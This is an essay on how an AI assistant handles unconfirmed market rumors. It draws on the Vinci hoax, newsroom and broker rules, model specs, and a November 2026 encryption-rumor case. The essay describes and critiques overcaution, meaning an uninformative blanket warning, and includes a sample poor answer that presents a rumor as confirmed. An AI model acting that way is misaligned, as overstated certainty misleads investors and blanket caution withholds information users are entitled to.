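No published study appears to have tested assistants on live stock rumors by comparing their saved answers with what later happened. The closest test on deal rumors is in *BizCompass* (2026), a set of business tasks for language models. The model reads a news article or tweet about a merger and labels it "complete" or "rumour." It can often choose the right label from the wording alone, without judging how likely the deal is.

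The other tests don't show how assistants handle unconfirmed claims, because the researchers already knew the answers. The Stanford questions came from published articles, and NewsGuard used only claims that it could prove false. An assistant that rejected every claim would get a perfect score from NewsGuard, but it would be wrong on about a third of the takeover rumors from newspapers that Ahern and Sosyura studied.

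## Should an assistant repeat an unconfirmed report at all?

An assistant should usually repeat an unconfirmed report, as long as it also says where the claim came from and that nobody has confirmed it. It could follow one of three policies. Under *silence*, it leaves the claim out until the company or another official body confirms it. Under *attribution*, it reports the claim with its origin and status. Under *estimation*, it also judges how likely the claim is to be true. Newsrooms and brokers have faced the same choice for decades, and their rules mostly favor attribution. Estimation is worth adding when the assistant has evidence for a number. Silence makes the most sense when the user has not heard the claim and nobody can trace it beyond an anonymous account.

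### The Vinci hoax

The forged Vinci press release of 2016 is a well-documented example of the harm caused by repeating a claim too quickly. At 4:05 p.m. on November 22, the Paris office of Bloomberg News received an email that appeared to come from Vinci. According to the email, an internal audit had found accounting irregularities, the group had actually made a net loss, and it had dismissed its chief financial officer. Bloomberg's "speed desk," which turns press releases into instant alerts, sent the first alert 64 seconds later. Vinci's shares fell 18.28%.

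Bloomberg began deleting and correcting its alerts eight minutes after the first one. Vinci posted a denial on its website at 5:02 p.m., almost an hour after the first alert. Investors who sold because of the alerts lost €6.5 million, according to the ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

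The journalists told investigators that they had checked only the date and place on the release, and whether it looked like something from a company they knew. They had not read all 590 words. They had missed several clues:

- The wording was sensational and included legal phrases peculiar to English, although Vinci wrote to Bloomberg only in French.
- The domain name in the release was not that of Vinci's official website.
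- The release did not appear on that website.
- Less than a month earlier, Vinci had published a statement that showed it was in good financial health.

The AMF, the French markets regulator, fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019. In September 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal cut the fine to €3 million, because the regulator had given Bloomberg no credit for correcting the alerts quickly. Bloomberg said its journalists were "the victims of a sophisticated hoax" (Euronews, 2021) and appealed again. The Cour de cassation upheld the €3 million fine on February 14, 2024.

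The court rejected Bloomberg's argument that regulators may punish journalists for false information only if they profited from it or meant to mislead the market. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, spreading false information can count as market manipulation if the person "knew or should have known" that it was false. The law protects a journalist who follows the profession's rules, even if the story proves wrong, but not one who ignores them. The court punished Bloomberg because it skipped the checks. Under one of the professional codes the court relied on, from 1971, journalists should publish only information of known origin or add "the necessary reservations." Under a stricter 2019 code, they should report only facts whose origin they know.

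The case supports a short delay for checking more than it supports silence. Looking at Vinci's website would have taken seconds. A policy of staying silent until a report is confirmed might not have helped that afternoon, because the alerts seemed to relay a statement from the company itself, which would have counted as confirmation. An assistant would still have had to check whether the press release really came from Vinci.

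The court had no reason to consider whether a company that runs an assistant could claim the same protection as a journalist.

### The case for silence

Repeating a claim can make it more believable even when the speaker adds a caveat. Craig Silverman, who has studied how newsrooms handle rumors, warned in *How to deal with online rumours and debunking* that even a mild association with a rumor can add "a layer of credibility." A user may reasonably assume that a trusted assistant would not mention a claim unless it had some basis.

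Financial regulation also has a precedent for silence, though only in a draft rule. In 2008 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, proposed a single rule on rumors that deliberately left out an older exception for those the media had already published. *Regulatory Notice 08-68* (2008) explains that it was "not clear" that such rumors did less harm to the market. This is a good argument, since the tariff headline of April 2025 did far more damage on CNBC than it could have done from an obscure X account.

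The user may lose little by waiting for confirmation, because even if the rumor is true, the stock has often made much of its gain by the time they ask.

The main objection to waiting for confirmation is that it may never come. US companies rarely have to answer rumors, so an assistant that waited for a company's response might have nothing to tell the user for weeks. Meanwhile, the user, who has probably seen the headline, would get no warning that the report is unconfirmed. An assistant also misleads the user about what it found if it finds a widely repeated takeover report but says it sees "no clear reason" for a 12% jump.

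FINRA itself retreated. After receiving comments from the industry, it put the exception for published rumors back into its next draft in 2009.

### What newsrooms allow

News agencies sell speed to traders, so they have had to decide when a rumor is worth reporting. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says the agency "aims to report the facts, not rumours." But when a rumor affects a market, its journalists have a duty to tell readers why prices are moving, and to try to verify the rumor or "knock it down." If a market is moving exceptionally fast, Reuters may publish before it has done either. *Standards & Values* also says it is "better to be late than wrong," so a reporter in a fast market has to weigh the two instructions against each other.

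The exception seems meant for mornings like April 7, 2025. Reuters accurately attributed the tariff headline to CNBC, but readers learn very little about a claim's origin from the name of the last outlet to repeat it.

The Associated Press (AP) is stricter. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, reporters must attribute any disputable fact that the agency has not confirmed itself. They may use an anonymous source only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, and they cannot get the information any other way. AP also routinely requires more than one independent source and a manager's approval. It bans quoting social media posts when the author's real identity is unknown, so its reporters could not have quoted Hammer Capital or "Walter Bloomberg."

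If an assistant applied AP's conditions literally, it would exclude most takeover rumors, including many true ones. Nearly all the scoops that Ahern and Sosyura studied had anonymous sources, and anonymity had no link to accuracy. AP (2024) also requires anonymous material to be "information and not opinion or speculation." That condition fits Ahern and Sosyura's evidence better and is close to their distinction between reports of actual talks and pure speculation.

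Newsroom rules also rely on abilities that an assistant lacks. A Reuters reporter can phone the company, its bankers and the supposed bidder, but an assistant can usually only search for what others have published. It is much less able to disprove a rumor, so it should be more careful about implying that it has tried. However, a news agency sends its alert to thousands of people who had not heard the claim, while an assistant replies to someone who asked about the stock.

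Attribution also lets an assistant explain a price move caused by a false rumor. In May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke near the Pentagon spread on social media, and stock prices briefly fell. DL News argued that if a rumor causes a market move, "that is worth reporting, too." An assistant that told users about the photograph in those minutes, and said that nobody had confirmed an explosion, would have explained the fall without endorsing the picture. It would still have needed evidence that the photograph came before the fall, and evidence of that kind was missing for the tariff headline.

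### What brokers may repeat

For decades, New York Stock Exchange Rule 435(5) barred brokers from circulating sensational rumors that could affect the market. It made an exception for unsubstantiated information in "widely circulated public media" if the broker named the source and said the information was unsubstantiated.

FINRA's *Rule 435T. Miscellaneous Prohibitions* contains the same prohibition and exception, although FINRA's *Rule 435(5) Circulation of Rumors* marks the old interpretation as no longer applicable. FINRA moved the text to Rule 435T in May 2019, as part of a temporary set of rules for firms that belong to both FINRA and the exchange. These firms must also tell the exchange promptly if they have reason to think somebody started a rumor to influence prices.

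On April 7, 2025, the exception would have let a broker discuss the tariff headline once CNBC had read it on air, if the broker added that it was unsubstantiated. The exception probably would not have applied four minutes earlier, when only Hammer Capital had posted the headline. An assistant could sensibly make a similar distinction between claims that are already widespread and claims it would help spread.

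The rule is weaker on what counts as a source. A broker who told a client "CNBC is reporting this, but it's unsubstantiated" would seem to have complied, even though the client would not have learned that CNBC's own source was unknown. An assistant should also name the report's original source, or tell the user that it could not find one.

Adding a warning does not excuse repeating a known falsehood. FINRA's *6140. Other Trading Practices* forbids FINRA members from circulating information about a listed stock that they have "reasonable grounds for believing is false or misleading." An assistant that followed this standard could mention a rumor that the company had credibly denied, but only to explain that it was false.

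These rules bind brokers, not AI developers, but one of FINRA's reasons for caution also applies to assistants. *Rule 435(5)T Circulation of Rumors* calls for particular care from staff on phones and trading desks, because supervisors see less of their conversations than of written messages. Chats with an assistant leave a written record, but the public cannot see it, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if an assistant spreads a false claim.

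### The case for estimating

"Unconfirmed" describes both a newspaper's detailed account of merger talks and a post by someone who joined X last week. A user who hears only that word has to guess how much weight to give the claim, and most users have never seen figures on how often takeover rumors come true. An assistant that knows those figures, and how they differ between newspapers and unknown accounts, can help by sharing them.

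The closest thing to a rule for estimating whether a rumor is true is the revised draft in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-29* (2009). It would have let brokers discuss a rumor with other market participants when necessary to explain trading conditions, and "present one's view of the validity" of the information. Brokers would have had to name the origin where possible, avoid embellishment, and be as neutral and balanced as they could. However, the draft defined a rumor as a statement that was false, misleading, or "without a reasonable basis," so a well-sourced newspaper report might not have counted. FINRA meant the draft to replace both older rules, but both are still in its rulebook, so it apparently never took effect.

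Disaster responders have a similar problem because they must act on unverified social media posts. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes a system that assesses how uncertain such posts are and writes reports for responders. Its instructions tell the model to report "what is being claimed and where uncertainty exists." The researchers tested whether the uncertainty assessments changed the reports, but not whether the assessments were correct, because the truth is usually unavailable during a crisis. The system is therefore an example of how to estimate uncertainty, but not evidence that the estimates are reliable.

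A more serious objection is that a language model's confidence score may mean very little. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models can state useful levels of confidence without special training. But rewording the request for a score sometimes changed it enough to reverse a decision. Sampling several answers did not reliably help, because a model could confidently repeat the same error each time. The paper recommends using a model's confidence to decide what to check, and warns that showing it to users can create "false reassurance."

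That research concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, which differs from the chance that a rumor is true. A model could be 95% sure it had read an article correctly and still think the takeover it describes is unlikely. But the warning applies to any percentage a model produces by intuition. If an assistant gives a number, it should base that number on the details of the report and what happened after similar rumors, and tell the user it did so. If nobody has counted those outcomes, it is better to say only who reported the rumor.

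The assistant's estimate could also become news. If a popular assistant told thousands of people that a takeover had a 60% chance of happening, somebody would probably post a screenshot, and the number might move the price further. A rough range, given with the reasons for it, is less quotable than a precise figure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

AI developers publish general principles for their models' behavior. OpenAI released a new version of its principles, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, reorganizing them around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*; Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's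 emphasis on character and virtue.

None of the principles in this table mentions stock rumors, so the right-hand column is inference.

| Developer | Published principle | What it suggests about a rumor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Be truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Tell the user that the claim is unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Do not withhold a claim that may explain the price |
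| OpenAI | Account for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions | Consider whether the answer will spread a false report |
| OpenAI | Follow relevant social and professional norms | Look to newsroom and broker rules |
| Anthropic | Be calibrated, even if that conflicts with official bodies | Do not treat every denial as final |
| Anthropic | Volunteer information the user would want, unless something outweighs it | Mention the claim, but not in every case |
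| Anthropic | Treat a reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same message | Count the harm across all users who ask |

Together, these principles favor repeating an unconfirmed report with its source over leaving it out. They leave more room for disagreement about estimating how likely the report is to be true. Anthropic's emphasis on calibration supports giving a numerical probability when the evidence allows one, but an assistant can also be calibrated by calling a rumor "unlikely."

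Earlier versions of the Model Spec were more specific, and Mowshowitz considers the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) came closest to addressing rumors. It listed, as one error a model might make, sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person "that may get amplified through social media." It suggested remedies that included expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. A false report about a company is closely comparable, although OpenAI did not make the comparison.

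*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written guidance, reproduces guidance on uncertainty that lists "rapidly changing circumstances" as one cause. The guidance recommends ordinary conversational language and distinguishes having no leading guess from having one that could well be wrong. A plain phrase such as "this is probably not true, but I can't rule it out" would fit that guidance better than a bare percentage.

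Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two other relevant rules from the February 2025 version. The first was that the model should provide information "without giving regulated advice." Reporting a rumor, or estimating how likely it is to be true, is closer to information than to advice, whereas telling the user to buy the stock is advice. The second rule made expressing uncertainty a "guideline," the weakest level of instruction, which the context of a conversation could override. If that is still so, a user who asks for a one-line answer might not get the caveat. When a rumor is moving a stock, the assistant should keep the word "unconfirmed" however short the answer is.

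### A simple cost comparison

Whether attribution does more good than silence depends on how many users act on a claim despite the warning. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the rumor is true,
- *b* the benefit to a user of hearing about a true rumor,
- *c* the loss to a user who acts on a false one, and
- *a* the share of users who act despite the warning.

Reporting the rumor brings each user an average benefit of *p*·*b* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)·*a*·*c*. It therefore helps on average when *p*·*b* > (1 − *p*)·*a*·*c*, or equivalently when *a* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*b*/*c*).

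With *p* = 1/3 and *b* = *c*, the limit is one half. Suppose 900 users each ask about a different takeover rumor, 300 of the rumors are true, and *b* and *c* are both $100. Reporting the true rumors produces a benefit of $30,000. If 40% of the users who ask about false rumors act on them, they lose $24,000, so reporting helps overall. If 60% act, they lose $36,000, and silence would be better.

The limit falls quickly for less reliable rumors, or if a false rumor costs more than a true one is worth:

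| Chance that the rumor is true | Highest tolerable *a* if *c* = *b* | Highest tolerable *a* if *c* = 2*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Nobody seems to have measured *a* for people who ask an assistant about a stock. Wang and Saxena's evidence that the label "unconfirmed" weakens a false report comes from automated trading agents, not people.

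The formula also favors attribution, because it counts a benefit for every user who hears a true rumor but a loss only for those who act on a false one. This is reasonable if users mainly want to understand the price move. If they benefit only by trading, *a* belongs on both sides and cancels out. Reporting then helps only when *p*·*b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*, which at *b* = *c* requires the rumor to be more likely true than false. The typical newspaper takeover rumor would fail that test.

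However, the formula assumes that the user has not heard the rumor, and most users who ask about a sudden jump have probably seen the headline already. For them, the assistant adds only the warning. Suppose a rumor has a 10% chance of being true, *b* = *c*, and the warning lowers the share of users who act on the rumor from 40% to 20%. Reporting then does net harm of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 times *b* for each user who had not heard the rumor, and prevents losses of 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.18 times *b* for each user who had. It therefore helps overall if more than about 31% of users had already heard the rumor. These shares are invented, and the calculation ignores people who skip a profitable trade because of the warning, but it shows how silence can do more harm than reporting even when a rumor is very probably false.

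The result reverses if, as Silverman worries, a mention by the assistant makes users *more* likely to act. The mention then hurts both people who had heard the rumor and people who had not. The most important thing to find out is therefore whether a warning from an assistant lowers or raises *a*, and an experiment could settle this.

Other people's losses are missing too. If enough users buy on a false report, they push up the price for everyone else, including people who have never used the assistant. Some of the harm is a transfer, since whoever bought Vinci's shares at the bottom gained from those who sold, but the sellers were still harmed.

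The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although an assistant's policy could change it. If manipulators learn that a popular assistant will repeat any anonymous post as long as it adds a caveat, they have more reason to plant such posts, and the share of rumors that are true will fall. An assistant should therefore be stricter about anonymous posts than the formula implies for any single case. If the user has not mentioned the claim and its only source is an unknown account, the assistant can say that it found no confirmed explanation and that unverified posts are circulating, without repeating what they allege.

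## What should the answer say, and how should it change as evidence arrives?

A good answer states the claim, where it came from, whatever the company or another official body has said about it, and when the assistant last checked. If the evidence allows, it also estimates how likely the claim is to be true. An assistant can prepare such an answer in eight steps, and should repeat most of them when the user returns to the subject.

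### The procedure

1. State the claim exactly. "In talks," "has made an offer" and "has agreed to a deal" are three different claims, and evidence for the first does little for the third. If several versions are circulating, the assistant should keep them apart.
2. Find the origin and its time. The assistant should follow each page's credits back until it reaches one that cites nobody else, and note the time zone. At least one search should avoid the rumor's own words, for instance by combining the company's name with "statement" or "denies." If the trail ends at an anonymous account or runs in a circle, the user should hear that.
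3. Count independent sources, not links. Five people who attended the same briefing can each confirm that it took place, but they all depend on the same speaker for what they heard.
4. Check official channels, and note which part of the claim a response covers, since a narrow denial leaves the rest open.
5. Separate the price move from its supposed cause. The size and period of the move are facts that the assistant can report. Before it explains them, it should check whether the move began before the claim appeared, whether similar companies moved too, and whether there was other news. Often the most it can say is that the rise followed the report.
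6. Judge how likely each version of the claim is. A base rate is the best starting point if someone has counted similar cases. The assistant can then adjust for a few details of the report, without counting overlapping details twice.
7. Say what would settle the matter, and when. This could be an earnings date, a regulator's deadline or an announcement due that evening. If nothing is scheduled, the user should know that confirmation may never come.
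8. Date the answer, with the time of the last search.

The finished reply should answer the question and give the claim's status in its first sentence, rather than follow this order. Five or six sentences are usually enough, and a longer reply can mislead. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

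### How people read "likely" and "reportedly"

Readers interpret words for probability very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility." Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

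Readers can misinterpret probability words even when the words have been defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested such phrases on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to place them closer to 50% than the panel intended, but less so when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the words. An assistant can likewise write "unlikely, perhaps 10% to 20%."

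Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also lead people to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people whether a friend should try a medical treatment. Most recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a minority did when its success was "quite uncertain," though people gave the two phrases similar probabilities. Telling investors "there is some possibility of a bid" rather than "a bid is quite uncertain" could probably affect their decisions in the same way.

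"Reportedly" has a different problem. It doesn't indicate how likely the claim is or who reported it. An assistant should name the source instead, as in "Reuters says, citing three unnamed people." "Unconfirmed" is more useful because it at least describes the state of the evidence.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Stating uncertainty seems to reduce readers' trust only slightly if the assistant is specific about it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

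For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

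That experiment varied the system's doubt about its own answer, but an assistant can be certain that a rumor exists while doubting that it is true. The result still gives some reason to prefer "I found no confirmation from the company" to "it remains unclear." With the first wording, the user also learns that the assistant looked for confirmation.

Models don't necessarily express doubt when they should. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the language models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty without being asked, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Newer models may do better, but these results are one more reason not to rely on the confidence a model expresses.

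### A number, a range or no estimate

The right form depends on what somebody has counted:

| Evidence | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| A count of similar rumors and their outcomes | "About one in three newspaper takeover reports led to a public bid within a year" |
| Counts that disagree, or that fit the case loosely | "Probably between 10% and 30%" |
| No count, but good evidence in one direction | "Very likely, though I have no record of similar cases to base a number on" |
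| No count and little evidence | "I can't estimate this" |
| A specific official statement | The statement and its time, with no percentage for what it settles |

Figures such as 33% or 43% suggest more precision than the studies support, so "about a third" or "around 40%" is better. If the assistant can't estimate the likelihood of one claim, it should say so about that claim and still answer the rest of the question. For example, it may have no idea whether a takeover will happen but still know that the company has denied receiving an offer.

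### Blanket caution

If an assistant answers every question about a rumor with "This is unconfirmed, and stocks move for many reasons, so be careful," the user learns nothing about that particular rumor. The answer is nearly always true, but the assistant is equally likely to give it whether the rumor is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

If a third of 50 takeover rumors from newspapers are true, and 10% of 50 from unknown accounts are, then about 22% of all 100 are true. A user who hears the same warning each time and correctly guesses that average will give the anonymous rumors more than twice the probability they deserve, and the newspaper reports about a third too little. An assistant that called every newspaper report "probably true" would also mislead people, but readers could at least catch that mistake by checking the record, which they can't do with a warning that fits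 every case.

A cautious answer can also become inaccurate. If a company has specifically denied a rumor, "nobody knows whether this is true" understates what the assistant knows. If a regulator has confirmed part of the rumor, "this remains unconfirmed" is wrong.

### The encryption rumor of November 2026

The rumors about Anthropic in late November 2026 are a good test of the procedure because the claim kept changing. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a conflict of interest on this question. Anthropic had gone public that month at $83 a share. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the price fell into the $70s during a sell-off of AI stocks, then reached $107 on Monday, November 30, 36% higher than five days earlier.

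Meanwhile, people on social media claimed that an AI lab had broken widely used encryption. In most versions the target was RSA-2048, which protects much of today's internet. Much of post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand future quantum computers, relies on the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points).

*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives clock times for many of the events, apparently in New York time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described what he knew and did not know in a blog post, *Every call* (2026). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) is the source for the state of the rumor on Sunday, and *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) for Elon Musk's part in it. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), from the German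 finance site finanzen.net, covers the early share price rise. A matching Hindustan Times headline, *Anthropic prepares post-quantum encryption announcement amid cybersecurity concerns, sources say* (2026), gives the latest possible time for the Reuters report. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) is the main source for the government statements.

| New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
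| Nov. 25 | Aaronson writes that AI labs almost certainly have unpublished cryptographic results | Mowshowitz |
| Nov. 27, 3:01 p.m. | Aaronson says he has specific information about a coming theoretical result, but none about a practical break | Aaronson |
| Nov. 28–29 | Musk posts that he has heard of a lab algorithm that can break RSA-2048 | Tangermann |
| Nov. 29 | Anthropic engineer Steve Weis announces a new expert panel, then says his post was not a hint | Otto |
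| Nov. 30, 6:13 a.m. | finanzen.net reports that Anthropic's shares are rising | *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* |
| Nov. 30, by 11:07 a.m. | Reuters reports that Anthropic plans an announcement | Hindustan Times |
| Nov. 30, about 6 p.m. | Anthropic announces its lattice papers, and the panel publishes its assessment | Mowshowitz |
| Dec. 2, by 12:35 p.m. | US agencies disclose that AI companies have found other weaknesses | Mowshowitz; Soghoian |
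| Dec. 3, late in the day | The US standards agency NIST publishes a statement | Soghoian |

### Social media posts only

By Sunday the claim had spread widely, but very few people appeared to know anything firsthand. Musk had heard it from a "few people." Otto reported that the Guardian had described the rumors on Saturday and noted that no company had confirmed them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase mentioned another version, a fast general method for factoring large numbers, and said that public information did not support it. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of Aaronson's first post.

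Aaronson, the best source available, distinguished two claims that others merged. He expected a major theoretical result that would not endanger any encryption in use. He had also heard rumors of dangerous breaks in encryption, and he took them seriously because earlier rumors about mathematical breakthroughs at AI labs had often proved correct. But nobody has counted those earlier rumors, so an assistant had no base rate.

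An answer at 7:00 a.m. on November 30 could have read:

> Anthropic's shares are rising amid rumors that an AI lab has broken widely used encryption, but I found no confirmation. The claim about RSA-2048 comes from Elon Musk, who says he heard it from others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with some inside information, expects a theoretical result that doesn't endanger encryption in use. I can't estimate the chance that a lab has something more serious. The shares had already been recovering since last week, so the rumor may explain only part of the rise. A paper that outside experts can check would show what Anthropic has. I last checked at 7:00 a.m. New York time, November 30.

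The comment about the shares follows from the published figures. The shares were at $107, up 36% in five days, so they started at about $79. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that they gained more than 15% on Monday, so they probably began that day at about $93 or slightly less. Roughly half of the five-day rise therefore came before Monday.

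### Reuters cites its sources

Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak. They expected an announcement shortly, possibly that day. Reuters could not determine the exact nature of the problem, and its sources said much would depend on whether the flaw was theoretical or usable in practice. Anthropic and three US government bodies did not immediately respond.

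This was much better evidence than the weekend's posts. It made an announcement very likely, but it did not support the story about RSA-2048. On Sunday the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson, who said Anthropic had briefed him, had posted a hash of the paper's title. (A hash is a short code computed from a text. Anyone who guesses the text can use the hash to check the guess.) By 7:10 on Monday morning somebody had guessed the title, which concerned lattices and so gave a clue to the paper's subject. The match showed which title Hoskinson had committed to, but not that the paper was correct.

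At noon, an assistant could have answered:

> Anthropic probably has an encryption announcement coming, perhaps today. Reuters reports this, citing three unnamed people, and Anthropic hasn't commented. The subject is post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. That is different from the weekend's rumor about RSA-2048, which is still unsupported. Nobody has said publicly whether the discovery has any practical use. The shares are up sharply, but they were rising before the report appeared. I'd check again this evening. I last checked at noon New York time on November 30.

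Here is a poor answer to the same question:

> Anthropic's stock is soaring because the company has reportedly cracked RSA-2048, the encryption behind most of the internet. Reuters and leading experts have confirmed that a major announcement is imminent, and investors clearly believe it. Rumors can be wrong, so it's worth doing your own research.

Nearly every phrase has a fault:

- "Because" presents a guess about the price as a fact, although the shares had started rising earlier.
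- "Reportedly" hides the fact that the claim about RSA-2048 came from Musk's secondhand account.
- "Reuters and leading experts have confirmed" treats evidence for an announcement as evidence for a break. Reuters had only anonymous sources, and Aaronson had said he had no specific information about a practical break.
- "The market clearly believes it" uses the price as support for the rumor.
- The last sentence would fit any stock on any day. It comes after the false claim, and gives the user nothing particular to check.

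The answer also has no date, and doesn't mention that an announcement that evening could show it to be wrong.

### The papers and the expert panel

Anthropic announced four papers about two hours after US stock trading closed. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards. Anthropic said in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

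The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why. The new method's advantage grows with the size of each structured component in the lattice. The two standards fix that size at 256 and become more secure by adding components. For the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

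So it was true that Anthropic had found a faster attack on the mathematics behind the standards, but false that it had broken them. In *Now It Can Be Told*, a few hours before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) called the discovery a huge development that posed no imminent danger, and complained that people had accused him of spreading rumors. The panel and Anthropic differed somewhat about the attack's future. Anthropic had tried and failed to extend it into a practical threat, whereas the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

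At 7:00 p.m. on November 30, the answer should have changed to this:

> Anthropic announced a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new standards, but it does not break encryption that people use today. At real key sizes, the attack is slower than older methods. A panel of outside cryptographers agrees that it falls far short of breaking the standards, and expects it to improve. The papers don't show that anyone has broken RSA-2048, and they don't rule out the separate rumor that labs have other, unpublished results. Anthropic's shares gained more than 15% today, before the papers came out. I last checked at 7:00 p.m. New York time on November 30.

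The sentence about unpublished results would be the easiest for an assistant to leave out, because the mystery seemed to be over. The next day, Tangermann called the news a "total nothing burger," which fairly described the immediate danger from the lattice papers but not everything the rumors had claimed.

### The government statements

On Wednesday, December 2, three US government agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to Soghoian, but wanted organizations to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Eight technology companies backed the agencies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

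NIST said on Thursday that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not to the private discoveries. An assistant that quoted the statement as proof that the remaining rumors were false would have applied it to a claim it did not cover. An assistant could also have missed the statement, because NIST had not linked it from its home page or news pages.

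A fourth answer, at 9:00 p.m. on December 4, could have read:

> Part of last week's rumor has turned out to be true. US agencies say AI companies have found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but the agencies see no immediate, widespread threat. The cybersecurity specialist Christopher Soghoian says these weaknesses are separate from the lattice papers Anthropic published on Monday. No agency has named the affected methods, so the claim that someone broke RSA-2048 is still unconfirmed. NIST says it remains confident in the newer post-quantum standards. Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 on Thursday, but I can't tell how much this news contributed. I last checked at 9:00 p.m. New York time on December 4.

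The share price in that answer comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The article also says the shares "closed at $119.68," but its timestamp is 1:01 p.m. in New York, three hours before the market closes, so the figure cannot be Thursday's closing price. An assistant that compared the two times would leave it out.

Even this answer needed an update within a day. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and confirmed that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers.

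### How much of the rumor was true?

By December 5, each version of the rumor had a different status:

| Claim | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was about to announce a cryptographic result | True |
| That result could break encryption in use | False |
| AI labs had unpublished findings against encryption in use | True, according to the US government and both companies |
| A lab could break RSA-2048 | Unconfirmed |
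| The public faced an immediate threat | Denied by the US agencies and both companies |
| The rumor caused the rise in Anthropic's shares | Plausible for part of the rise, but not established |

The limited evidence about which method is affected points more toward elliptic curves, another common kind of encryption, than toward RSA. Soghoian collected the public clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used curve, was "broken," but added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, inferred something similar from the wording of the government's guidance. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both kinds were affected.

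It is also unclear whether the people who spread the RSA-2048 story knew about the real discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published exactly when they made those discoveries. The weekend's posts may have been a distorted leak or a wrong guess that happened to resemble the truth. An assistant that labeled the whole rumor "true" or "false" would be wrong about at least one version of it.

The share price would have been a poor guide to any of this. It rose before the papers appeared, held steady the morning after they disappointed people who expected a break, and then climbed another 15%, from $107 on Monday to a record on Thursday.

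### When to search again, and how to correct an answer

An assistant should search again whenever its next reply depends on the rumor's status and that status could have changed. For example, it should search again if the user asks "So is it true?" 40 minutes later, but it doesn't need to if the user asks what RSA stands for. It also has good reason to search again after another large price move, when a time at which it expected news has passed, or when the user mentions a new report. If the user mentions a new report, the assistant should look for it before agreeing or disagreeing.

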